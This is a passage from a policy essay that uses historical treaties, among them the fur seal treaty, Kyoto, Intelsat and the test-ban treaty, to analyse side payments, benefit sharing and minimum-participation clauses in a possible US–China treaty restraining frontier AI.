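American officials expected the herd to recover quickly once hunting at sea stopped. They projected that the United States could take 262,000 skins worth $9.17 million over fifteen years. After giving away 30 per cent, it would keep about $6.4 million from a herd that was otherwise heading for commercial extinction. Russia was in the same position with a smaller herd, and Canada gave up an industry that had almost vanished.

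Japan gave up more. The American projection put its share of the Pribilof harvest at an average of about 2,600 skins a year, far fewer than its sealers had just taken at sea. But the catch at sea had halved since 1905, and Japan would receive these skins without paying for ships and crews. It would also get a share of the Russian harvest and protection for its own herd. The import ban probably mattered too, because London was a major market for sealskins and Britain would now refuse those taken at sea.

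The treaty also protected Canada and Japan if the United States stopped the harvest, as Congress did for five years from 1912. During such a halt, each country was entitled to $10,000 a year as long as the herd numbered at least 100,000, although the United States could later recover this money, with interest, from their share of the skins. The House committee had warned that the partners would probably go back to hunting at sea after fifteen years if their shares proved worth less to them. They did not, and the treaty lasted thirty years, until the Second World War, according to the American ocean agency NOAA's history, *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*.

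In 1957, the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and Japan agreed on a successor treaty that again gave Canada and Japan 15 per cent shares. If the members could not settle a violation, any one of them could end the whole treaty with nine months' notice. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* calls this a very strong punishment, since all four countries would lose if open hunting resumed.

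So payments can work between rivals. Russia and Japan signed the first treaty six years after fighting a war, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the second during the Cold War. But neither sealskins nor refrigerants affected the military balance.

### Russia's price for Kyoto

Russia received emission rights and trade concessions for joining the Kyoto Protocol. After the United States refused to ratify, the Protocol could not take effect without Russia, which gave Russia a strong bargaining position.

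The Kyoto Protocol's targets already favoured Russia. It only had to keep its average emissions in 2008–2012 at the 1990 level, but its economy had collapsed since then. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya report in *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol* that Russia's emissions were 38 per cent below the 1990 level in 1999 and still 30 per cent below it in 2004. Russia could therefore meet its target without doing anything and sell the emission rights it didn't need, so the negotiators had in effect built a side payment into the target.

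That was not enough to persuade Russia to ratify. In 2002 a deputy economy minister complained that Russia had no economic interest in the Kyoto Protocol. The American withdrawal had removed a large potential buyer of emission rights, which probably lowered their price. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2004), Russia could still earn billions of dollars, but ratification was purely a question of foreign policy. Russia wanted the European Union's support for joining the WTO and needed something to offer in return.

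The EU and Russia reached a deal in Moscow on 21 May 2004. The EU backed Russia's entry to the WTO and dropped its demand that Russia raise domestic energy prices to world levels, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004). India Environment Portal's *Conditional support* reported that Russia agreed to a smaller change, doubling its domestic gas price by 2010. President Vladimir Putin said WTO entry and the Kyoto Protocol were not linked. He then said the EU had "met us halfway" on trade and that Russia would speed up ratification, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia’s WTO bid*. Russia ratified the Protocol in November, and it took effect in February 2005.

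The timing suggests that the concession mattered, since Russia had delayed for years and then ratified within six months of it. Some of Russia's earlier opposition may have been a bargaining tactic. Günter Verheugen, a European commissioner, told the German parliament in January 2004 that Russia seemed to want easier terms for joining the WTO in return for ratifying.

However, the EU's side payment secured Russia's participation but very little in the way of emission cuts. Russia expected its emissions to be about 25 per cent below the 1990 level even at the end of 2012. If it sold its spare emission rights, the buyers could emit more without Russia emitting any less. Russia then declined to take on a target for the years after 2012.

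The EU's bargain with Russia is an example of issue linkage, in which states combine negotiations on separate issues. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, explain that linkage can discourage free-riding if members can deny outsiders the benefits of the second issue, as they can with some kinds of technological cooperation. A stable climate benefits everyone, but members can keep a new technology largely to themselves. The EU's support for Russia only partly fitted this model, because the EU could withhold it until Russia promised to ratify, but a one-time concession gave Russia little reason to accept further limits later.

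### Duties that wait for assistance

The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, requires members to simplify their customs procedures, for example by publishing their rules and letting traders submit documents before goods arrive. Each developing country sorts these duties into three categories. It carries out those in Category A from the start, or within a year if it is one of the poorest countries. It carries out those in Category B after a delay that it chooses. Category C is for duties that it needs both time and outside help to carry out, and they don't apply until it has the capacity.

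Like the funding rule in the Montreal Protocol, this protects poor countries whose donors don't pay, but it could also let a government delay indefinitely by saying it wasn't ready. The agreement therefore requires countries to announce dates and report on their arrangements with donors. If a country still says it lacks the capacity, a group of five independent experts can examine the claim.

The agreement is only modest evidence that assistance overcomes reluctance, because faster customs clearance benefits the country that introduces it. WTO economists estimated in 2015 that full implementation would cut members' trade costs by about 14 per cent on average. The most serious resistance came from India, for reasons unrelated to the cost of customs reform. India blocked the agreement's adoption in July 2014 to gain protection for its public food stocks. It gave way in November after the United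 States accepted that members would not bring cases against such stocks until they had agreed on a permanent solution.

The Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which took effect in September 2025, forbids subsidies for illegal fishing and, with some exceptions, for fishing overfished stocks. It also provides for a voluntary fund to help developing countries carry out their duties, for example by improving their data on fish stocks. Only countries that have accepted the agreement can receive project money, so developing countries that stay out give up a small but definite benefit.

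Most of the members whose acceptance brought the agreement into force had accepted it before the fund invited its first proposals in June 2025. They knew a fund was coming, but it is hard to say how much that influenced them. The fund pays for administration and does not replace the subsidies a country gives up, so it can help a willing government that lacks trained staff but offers little to one that wants to keep subsidising its fleet. India and Indonesia, two of the largest fishing nations, had not accepted the agreement when it took effect.

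### Why climate finance causes more disputes

In 2009 rich countries promised to provide and mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries deal with climate change. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, calculates that they first reached that amount in 2022. The charity Oxfam put the real value that year at no more than $35 billion. Much of the money was lent, and the OECD counts loans in full, while Oxfam counts only the part that amounts to a gift. Oxfam also discounts projects that have little to do with climate.

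Governments have never agreed on a definition that would settle the argument over climate funding. The Montreal Protocol's fund has an easier task, because experts can estimate what it costs to convert a factory. It is much harder to say what a country would have spent on power stations, farming and flood defences without climate change, or how much of the difference others should pay.

It is also unclear who owes the money. At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with rich countries taking the lead, but didn't decide how much each country would pay. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion, and an Indian delegate called the outcome an "optical illusion". A cut in Indian emissions benefits every country, so each donor would prefer that another donor pay for it, as with the three concerned states in the earlier example.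 In early 2025 the United States cancelled about $4 billion that it had pledged to the Green Climate Fund, and no other donor had a duty to make up the difference.

The payments also have little effect on whether states join, since nearly every state already belongs to the Paris Agreement. Many developing countries have instead made part of their Paris targets conditional on foreign help. This resembles Category C, except that no experts check whether the country lacks the means or whether donors have provided enough.

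### Paying for results without rewarding delay

Payments worked best in the seal treaty because the United States and Russia expected to gain much more than they gave away, and because everyone could count the skins. Canada and Japan received their shares at the end of each season, so the United States and Russia could withhold the next delivery if hunting at sea resumed. The payments also varied with the harvest, so a larger herd meant more skins for everyone.

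Payment on delivery requires the recipient to bear the cost first and trust the donor to pay later. *Financial Transfers*, a game-theory study of climate agreements, compares payment for results with payment after a country has invested but before its emissions have fallen. In the study, paying after investment makes cooperation possible in the widest range of cases, but paying for results costs donors least where it works. If donors can commit the money in advance, paying for results is best on both counts. The United States dealt with the same problem by giving Canada and Japan an advance that it could recover later.

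Paying reluctant states can also make others reluctant. In the ten-state example with four committed payers, each payer ends up with about 2.75 and each recruit with about 9, so every state would rather be a recruit. Hoel and Schneider (1997) found in *Incentives to participate in an international environmental agreement* that a country can become less willing to commit if it expects to be paid as an outsider. If this effect is strong enough, total emissions end up higher than they would without payments.

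A treaty can reduce this risk by offering the same terms to early and late joiners and by paying only those that have joined, as the fisheries fund does. A fixed formula also helps because a state gains less by waiting for a better offer. None of these measures works well against a state whose participation is essential. Russia got more by waiting because the others needed its ratification, and Japan obtained the same share of American skins as Canada because its ships could have ruined any deal that left it out. Japan's sealers had been hunting the American herd for only ten years, so the payment for ending the hunt also rewarded Japan for having allowed it.

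## What could be paid for restraint in AI, to whom, and by whom?

The United States or China could pay the other for restraint in AI, the two could pay third states, or a fund could cover treaty members' costs of complying. A deal between the two rivals matters most but is the hardest to arrange, because the price could be enormous and some kinds of payment would help the recipient build better AI.

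### Which rival would have to pay?

If an equal treaty would not satisfy the leader, the laggard could offer concessions, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. The table extends their example to show when this can work. As before, the treaty is worth 1 to each state, the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race, and racing has a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0.

| Value of winning | Leader's payoff from racing | Laggard's payoff from racing | Least the leader needs | Most the laggard would give |
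|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.08 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 2.5 | 1.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

In the last row, the leader needs more than the laggard would give. No deal is possible once winning is worth more than about 2.2, because the two states together then get more from racing than from the treaty. The size of the lead affects how much the laggard has to give but not this limit, which rises if the states think catastrophe is more likely. If both put the risk at 30 per cent, a deal is possible even when winning is worth 2.5, because the leader needs only 0.4 and the laggard would give up to 0.65.

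The simplest concession may be to write unequal terms into the treaty. Giving the leader a higher limit on training compute might make the treaty worth 1.2 to the leader and 0.8 to the laggard, which would be enough in the first row without a separate payment. But a treaty that preserved the lead indefinitely could alarm the laggard, which might then ask for its own compensation.

If the United States is ahead in AI, China could offer it reliable supplies of rare earths, better access to the Chinese market, or unusually thorough inspections in return for restraint. Inspections look especially promising because they would ease American fears of secret cheating, though China would have to give up some secrecy. Rare earths would arrive in regular shipments, like the sealskins under the 1911 fur seal treaty, so China could stop delivering them if the United States broke its word.

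If the terms favoured the United States, it would have to offer China something in return. Tariff relief has two advantages for Washington: it does little for China's AI programme, and it could be withdrawn after a breach. But the two governments already bargain over tariffs, and China may be able to get cuts by conceding something much easier than restraint in AI. Lower tariffs also seem too little to compensate China for risking permanent American dominance. Looser chip controls would matter more to China's AI developers, and Washington would hesitate to offer them for that reason.

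Rivals could also be guaranteed access to future American models. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) argue in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that a state has less reason to race if it expects to share in the benefits anyway. They suggest that if the United States were very dominant, it might offer rivals restricted benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe.

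Such a guarantee should depend on restraint, because racing would become less risky for China if it could lose and still collect the benefits. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, increasing the value of losing from 0 to 0.3 increases the laggard's payoff for racing from 0.27 to about 0.49. A promise about a distant future in which the winner no longer needs anything from the loser is also hard to believe. Access that starts now and continues year by year would be more credible, because China could resume development if the access stopped.

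In *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and the leader shares its know-how. Developers would publish their model designs, training methods and safety techniques, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario. Companies in several countries could then catch up with the leaders. The leading state would give up much of its advantage in return for limits on its rival and a decade in which to make AI safer.

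That is a good bargain for a government that agrees with Kokotajlo that loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues. With a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, the leader in Aarne and Petrie's main example has an expected payoff of only 0.6 from racing and would join without compensation. A government that put the risk at 10 per cent would probably see Plan A as a large gift to its rival. The scenario's authors give something like it only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

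In Plan A, countries also limit their economic growth through a cap-and-trade system for compute. If a country could sell permits it didn't need, a generous allocation would work as a side payment, as Russia's easy Kyoto target did. The allocation would share that target's weakness, since a country could sell permits for computing it had never planned to do.

### What third states could get for joining

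Most third states would give up little by joining, so the leading states could pay them much less. Dennis and colleagues describe three kinds of benefit these countries could receive: resources for developing AI, such as compute and training for engineers; access to finished AI systems; and a share of the money AI earns. Donors may want to help poor countries grow, make them less dependent on foreign technology, or win their support. These aims can conflict, because a donor trying to enlarge a treaty would withhold benefits from countries that stayed out, even if those countries most needed help to reduce poverty.

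Access to AI models is only a modest reward when companies already sell it almost everywhere. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries, so a treaty would have had to offer better models or lower prices. A ChatGPT Plus subscription then cost $240 a year, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. At that price, the $100 million the United States had pledged for AI in developing countries would have bought a year's subscription for about 417,000 people.

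About a third of the world's population lacked reliable internet access, and only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Governments there may prefer money for networks and electricity. Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients can value cash more than goods of the same price, because they can spend it on whatever they need.

Donors would want to be able to withdraw the benefits from a state that broke the treaty, but a country whose hospitals and tax offices relied on American models could suffer badly if Washington cut off access during an unrelated quarrel. Dennis and colleagues warn that donors could use the benefits for coercion, and that a country that had planned around promised benefits could end up worse off than before if the promise were broken. A treaty could reduce these dangers by letting an independent panel decide when to suspend benefits, or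 by releasing a country from some duties if donors failed to deliver, as the ozone treaty does in part.

China's offers to poorer countries would also affect the price of their restraint. Its Global AI Governance Initiative names "shared benefits" as one of three principles and promises these countries infrastructure and AI services. If Beijing attached no safety conditions, a Western offer that did would have to be enough better than China's to make up for them. The two rivals could avoid bidding against each other by agreeing on common conditions, which is another reason for them to negotiate with each other first.

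The UN's plans are meant to spread the benefits of AI more widely. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that billions of people could miss out on them. In 2024 the UN's AI Advisory Body proposed a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power, data and skills, and Guterres has since suggested a target of $3 billion. The fund would depend on voluntary contributions and would not require recipients to accept limits on AI. It could still make a later treaty easier to join, because a country needs trained officials and engineers to apply safety rules. But the fund would give governments no reason to join if they could get the money anyway.

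### Votes and shares for middle powers

Richer third states may care less about subsidies than about having a say. They also have an alternative to joining a project led by someone else. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers", AI-capable countries other than the United States and China, build frontier models together. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside those two. The bridge powers could probably assemble enough compute to produce frontier models within a few years, but keeping up afterwards would take much more investment.

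A credible project of this kind would let middle powers ask for more in return for restraint. It could also tempt them to start frontier work partly to be paid to stop. Japan's late entry into the seal hunt similarly earned it a share of the skins under the seal treaty.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines how the United States shared a strategic technology without giving up control. Intelsat was an international organisation for satellite communications, founded in 1964 by the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested capital and paid for their use of the satellites. In exchange, they got the service, a return on their investment and free access to the inventions and technical data. Their companies also won contracts in proportion to their country's investment if their bids were competitive.

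Votes depended on how much each country used the system. The United States started with 60.1 per cent, and under the first agreement its share could not fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed 12.5 per cent on top of the US share. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so the United States needed at least some European votes. If members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent to prevent a European veto.

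European governments accepted these terms because they lacked the technology to build a rival system and because the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent. By then Intelsat had covered the whole world, and it kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade.

Intelsat is encouraging evidence that allies will accept a minority vote if they get a useful service and a promise of more influence later. It is much weaker evidence about the main rival. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, which remained small. The Soviet absence did Intelsat little harm, but a rival AI project outside a safety treaty could defeat the treaty's purpose. Forethought acknowledges that the military uses of AGI would make sharing harder. It also notes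 that the United States depends on allies for chips and chipmaking machines, which would give those allies a stronger position than they had in 1964.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and several countries important to the chip industry. They would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and votes, enough to win most decisions, but the biggest would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

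Countries that stayed out of the project but stopped frontier training would get cheap, restricted access to its models, permission to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share 10 per cent of the equity, with half divided equally among them and half divided by population.

A small state without a frontier developer would receive this equity without giving anything up. China would have to close down its frontier programme, and would receive about 0.9 per cent of the equity if every country qualified. It could buy more shares and join as an ordinary member, and the proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this more likely. But the United States would still control most decisions. The promise to respect China's sovereignty might matter more to Beijing than the shares, but China would have to trust the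 group that was building superintelligence to keep it. The plan looks well suited to recruiting allies and third states, but China would probably need a share of control close to the American one to accept it.

### When payment helps the recipient catch up

The ozone fund could modernise a Chinese refrigerator factory without making China a more dangerous rival. Chips and training methods lack that advantage, because a state can use them for frontier AI as well as for hospitals or schools.

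Nuclear diplomacy has had the same problem for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that promise not to acquire nuclear weapons can get help with peaceful nuclear technology, some of it through the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) Technical Cooperation programme. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) studied the programme's projects since 1972 and found that states that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle were significantly more likely to pursue weapons. The fuel cycle includes steps such as enriching uranium, which can produce material for a reactor or a bomb.

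The result doesn't prove that the help caused the weapons programmes, since a government already thinking about a bomb has good reason to request help with enrichment. Hymans (2011) even argues that civil nuclear cooperation has often made it harder for developing countries to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* attributes the good record of energy programmes largely to governments that feared proliferation and took steps to prevent it. This record suggests that donors can safely share a dual-use technology if they withhold the most sensitive parts and watch what recipients do with the rest.

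In AI, the most sensitive parts would be large amounts of training compute and detailed knowledge of how to train frontier models. Dennis and colleagues note that each resource is of limited use without the others, so a country without skilled engineers could not build a frontier programme with chips alone. That makes sharing with most third states safer but does little to reassure Washington about China, which has the engineers and is mainly short of advanced chips.

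Sharing technology could also change whether the recipient races at all. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which technology from the leader brings a laggard close enough to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. In Roussel and colleagues' model, however, closing the gap can help, because equal rivals may both pause in conditions where a laggard would race. The effect therefore depends on how far behind the recipient is and whether sharing closes the gap or only narrows it.

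The most common remedy is to provide services and keep the hardware. A donor can adjust or withdraw cloud computing at any time, whereas a state can keep chips after leaving a treaty. Some cloud providers give customers direct virtual access to chips, which would let them train their own models if they had enough capacity. Others offer ready-made tools for building applications. A treaty could give most members these tools, or access to a finished model over the internet, and reserve direct access to chips for approved projects.

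Access to AI models works better as an incentive for third states than for China, because Chinese developers could use it for distillation, which means training their own models on the provider's outputs. The provider could limit how many questions each customer asked and look for suspicious patterns, but tighter limits would make the access less valuable.

A joint project must also choose how much to share with its members. Intelsat shared all its technical information with them. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a reply to a critic suggests that an AI project could share much less. Each founder might hold an encrypted piece of a model's weights, so that none could run the model alone. Forethought's later proposal would require two thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, if this proves technically feasible.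 This arrangement would also restrain the United States, which might otherwise take over the project once it had succeeded.

Money and trade concessions strengthen the recipient's AI programme less directly than chips do. A government can spend extra income on chips, but American export controls limit China's supply of the best ones however much it can pay. Tariff relief would therefore help China's frontier developers less than chips of the same value. Direct payments to Beijing would be very hard to get through the US Congress, so trade concessions are more realistic.

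Plan A tries to solve this by making progress reversible. Both countries could build more data centres, but each would need a way to destroy what the other had built since the deal, in case the deal collapsed. Each might hold a switch to disable the other's new chips. Or each might build its data centres where the rival could destroy them without starting a war, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Without something like this, a treaty's collapse could be very dangerous. Aarne and Petrie warn of a "compute overhang", in which states suddenly turn large amounts of computing power to work the treaty had forbidden.

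However, no switch can destroy knowledge. One critic of Plan A argued in the discussion of its announcement that open research might reveal a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. Someone pointed out in reply that the plan also tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms. Even so, a state that had received the leader's training methods would still have them after the deal ended. Know-how is therefore the riskiest thing to give a rival, unless both sides are confident the treaty will last.

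### A fund for the costs of complying

A compliance fund raises fewer of these difficulties because it would pay for the safety measures themselves. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty requiring audits of models, security and company governance, overseen by a network of public AI safety institutes. By early 2025 Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up such institutes or similar bodies. Most other countries had not, and a fund could train auditors there or pay an existing institute to do the audits.

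Inspecting data centres would probably cost more than the ozone fund. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial equipment for checking compliance with Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data centre. The initial sum could be several times the ozone fund's three-year budget, but the United States and China could easily afford it, so the cost of inspections is unlikely to keep them from signing.

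Rival states may worry much more about what inspectors would learn than about what verification would cost. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that near-term research and policy changes could reduce both the costs and the security concerns. Governments could fund this research before agreeing on a treaty. It would give neither rival much of a lead, so it is one of the few things they could fund together without much risk.

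The fund would also need contributors. Dennis and colleagues consider having AI companies give up part of their profits, or having a public body collect and distribute the money. They note that large-scale international redistribution from a single industry would be unusual and raise unresolved legal questions. Companies and their shareholders would probably resist, and a country with few AI companies would find a levy easier to support than the United States would.

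Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, suggests a voluntary fee. A go-between would match AI companies that could benefit from sharing compute or data, charge them for the danger added by speeding up their work, and spend the money on AI safety research. Companies would use the service if the fee was lower than both their gain from cooperating and the cost of arranging a deal themselves.

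Even this fund could speed up the race, because some safety research also makes models more capable. In Kapelko's model, if 30 per cent of the funded work has this effect, only 70 per cent of the money improves safety and the rest accelerates AI development. If that share is high enough, collecting more money no longer helps. A treaty fund that paid for safety research would also need to choose its projects carefully. Paying for inspectors and secure buildings carries much less of this risk.

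The ozone fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs of complying with the treaty, and the same rule could cover many expenses in AI. Experts could compare the price of a data centre with and without inspection equipment. The extra cost of security is harder to estimate, because companies would pay for some protection anyway to keep competitors from stealing their models. A pause would stop some chips from being used for training, but experts could estimate the owners' lost income and subtract what they earned by running existing models on those chips.

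They couldn't do the same for a forgone lead. Nobody can observe the race that a treaty prevented, and the value of winning it depends on contested guesses. In Aarne and Petrie's example, the leader's price ranges from nothing to 0.44 under plausible guesses about the risk and the prize. A government that expected compensation would have reason to argue for the highest figure, and no expert committee could show it was wrong. Washington and Beijing would have to settle the price of a lead by political bargaining, as the EU and Russia did over Kyoto.

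## Do minimum-participation clauses help, or do they hand out vetoes?

Almost all environmental treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have ratified them. A minimum-participation clause can assure each state that the treaty won't bind it while its competitors remain free. If the threshold is so high that every state's ratification is needed, no state can refuse and still benefit from the others' restraint. But any state can then block the treaty, or demand something in return for ratifying.

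### All ten or nothing

In the ten-state example, a threshold of ten gives each state 6.5 if it ratifies and nothing if it refuses, so all ten ratify without the need for payments or trade restrictions.

The clause is hard to enforce if nine states ratify and the tenth refuses, because the nine would get 5.5 each by going ahead anyway and nothing by keeping to the clause. The tenth would then get 9, so it will refuse if it expects the others to drop the clause. The remaining states face the same problem each time another backs out, until only four are left, the size at which the treaty would be stable without a clause.

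Governments can't drop a clause overnight, though. Nine states that wanted to go ahead would have to agree on and ratify a new text, and the holdout would have to wait for its benefits too. If the delay reduced the value of free-riding by more than about 28 per cent, from 9 to below 6.5, the holdout would do better to ratify at once and get 6.5. The threat is therefore more believable when the clause is hard to change and delay sharply reduces the value of free-riding.

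With a threshold of nine, no single state could block the treaty, but one could free-ride, and all ten would like to be that state. A threshold of ten prevents this free-riding but lets any state block the treaty. Each state's ratification is then worth 6.5 to each of the other nine, or 58.5 in total, and a state willing to put the treaty at risk can ask for a share of that.

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, ask why states that are tempted to free-ride would accept a minimum-participation clause. In their model, states first choose the threshold, then decide whether to sign, and finally decide how much to do. They choose a threshold that leads only some of them to join. This explains why all the states at a negotiation often support the clause, including some that don't intend to sign.

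In the ten-state example, a threshold of eight would raise a member's payoff from 0.5 under the treaty of four to 4.5, and an outsider's from 4 to 8. A state that expected to stay out would prefer a threshold of eight to one of ten, because it would get only 6.5 if everyone had to join. States that didn't yet know whether they would be members would choose ten, since the average payoff is 6.5 with ten members and 5.2 with eight. All this assumes that states keep to the threshold they chose, even though seven of the eight would still gain by going ahead if the last one refused to join.

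### Experiments with thresholds

People in laboratory experiments turn down partial agreements more often than their payoffs would suggest. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, had 88 people play a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each player had 20 points per round to keep or put into a common pool. In one version, every point in the pool returned 0.4 points to each player, so contributing a point helped the group but left the contributor 0.6 points worse off. Players could volunteer for an organisation whose members had to contribute everything. It formed only if all the volunteers agreed after learning how many of them there were.

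When three of the four players volunteered, going ahead would give each volunteer about 23.3 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed, and would give the fourth player 44. The volunteers went ahead in only 23 per cent of these cases. When all four volunteered, each could get 31.5 points, and they went ahead 69 per cent of the time. In another version, the pool paid 0.65 points, and three volunteers could nearly double their points by going ahead. They did so in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 91 per cent for groups of four.

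The threat to abandon a partial treaty may therefore be more believable than the arithmetic implies. However, these players stayed in the same groups, so they might have rejected a three-player deal in order to bring in the fourth player later.

Another experiment made that tactic less useful by changing the groups between rounds. Groups of six voted on a threshold, and then the players decided one by one whether to join. Joining cost a player 10 and gave everyone 4.5. When the best outcome required all six to join, for a gain of 17 each, thresholds were highly effective. In another version, contributions beyond the third produced nothing, so the best treaty had three members. Each member would gain 3.5 and each outsider 13.5, and players often deliberately blocked the deal.

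McEvoy and Stranlund (2020) model how an aversion to inequality could lead players to do this. Lowering the threshold may not help either. The economist Anke Gerber found that weaker rules did not produce more agreements than a rule requiring everyone to join.

Governments have more at stake than people playing for a few euros, but legislators can react similarly. In July 1997 the US Senate resolved 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period. An AI treaty that restrained American companies but not Chinese ones would very likely meet the same objection.

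### Five thresholds in practice

Treaties have used very different thresholds, with very different results.

| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | Agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 1997 | 2005 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 ratifications, covering 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 |
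| Information Technology Agreement | Participants with about 90% of world trade in the products | December 1996 | 1997 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 ratifications | 1993 | 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Ratification by 44 named states | 1996 | Not in force |

Kyoto's second condition gave Russia its bargaining power. The United States had produced 36.1 per cent of the emissions that counted, and Russia 17.4 per cent. Once the United States refused to ratify, the other countries could reach 63.9 per cent with Russia but only 46.5 per cent without it. Russia began using this power well before the EU offered to support its entry to the WTO. In 2001 the parties nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests, from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes a year. With a threshold of 40 per cent, the Protocol could have taken effect about two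 years earlier without either country.

The Paris Agreement's minimum-participation clause counted the whole world's emissions, so no single state could block the treaty. China, with about 20 per cent of emissions, and the United States, with about 18 per cent, joined on the same day, 3 September 2016, which gave each the assurance that such a clause is meant to provide. But the treaty took effect quickly largely because it requires so little, and President Barack Obama could join without the Senate's approval.

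Under the Information Technology Agreement, governments abolished tariffs on products such as computers and chips. They had to treat all WTO members the same, so exporters in countries outside the agreement also benefited. Requiring signatories to account for 90 per cent of the trade kept this free-riding small without giving small exporters a veto. The first signatories accounted for about 83 per cent, and enough others joined within a few months to meet the threshold. China stayed out until 2003. By the time governments wanted to add more products, China's share of the trade had become too large for them to leave it out, and the talks stalled until China and the United States reached an understanding in November 2014.

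The 44 states named in the test-ban treaty had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the negotiations. Naming them was meant to ensure that no state able to build a bomb stayed outside. India objected to the clause and refused to sign. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, China signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Nine of the 44 are now missing, and the treaty can't enter into force without them, even though more than 170 states have ratified it.

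The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The other states have kept this clause for three decades, so the threat of having no treaty in force is credible. It has not persuaded every holdout because several of the 44 would rather keep the option of testing, and an all-or-nothing choice persuades only states that want the treaty. The signatories did build a worldwide network of sensors, which detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, but on-site inspections have to wait until the treaty is in force.

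The Chemical Weapons Convention put pressure on the leading powers instead of giving them a veto. When Hungary provided the 65th ratification, the last one needed for the treaty to enter into force, in October 1996, neither the United States nor China had ratified. Both did so on 25 April 1997, four days before the treaty took effect. Had they stayed out, they would have had no say in setting up the inspection agency and would have faced restrictions on trade in some chemicals. It helped that the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons. A group of middle powers would find it much harder to draw Washington and Beijing into an AI treaty this way, because neither has decided to give up frontier development.

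### Which states should an AI treaty wait for?

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 70 per cent of the compute suitable for training frontier models, China has 15 per cent, and all other states together have 15 per cent. The effect of a minimum-participation threshold would then depend heavily on what it counts.

| The treaty takes effect after ratification by | Could it start without the US? | Could it start without China? | Could one third state block it? |
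|---|---|---|---|
| Any 20 states | Yes | Yes | No |
| States with 60% of compute | No | Yes | No |
| States with 86% of compute | No | No | No |
| The United States and China | No | No | No |
| Ten named states, including both | No | No | Yes |

Under the first rule, twenty countries with no frontier developer could bring into force a treaty that restrained none of the leading companies. Under the second, the United States could end up restraining only itself. The threshold would have to be above 85 per cent to make China indispensable, but then the United States and China couldn't bring the treaty into force without third states.

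Shares of compute are also hard to measure. Governments would argue over whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf should count as American, and each could add chips to increase its share. Kyoto and the Montreal Protocol used emissions or consumption in a fixed base year, but base-year figures for compute would soon be out of date.

Naming the United States and China in the clause is simpler and gives them little power they don't already have. Neither is likely to accept a limit on training if the other can ignore it, so either can already defeat the treaty by staying out, whatever the clause requires. Naming the Netherlands or South Korea would give those countries a new veto and a reason to ask for payment. Their cooperation matters most for controlling chips, so the treaty could require their ratification only for the chip rules.

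Existing drafts leave this question open. The closing articles of the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues cover revision and withdrawal but set no minimum number of ratifications for entry into force. The two rivals would start as the only members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so either could block any amendment or any inspection of a suspected site, including a site on its own territory.

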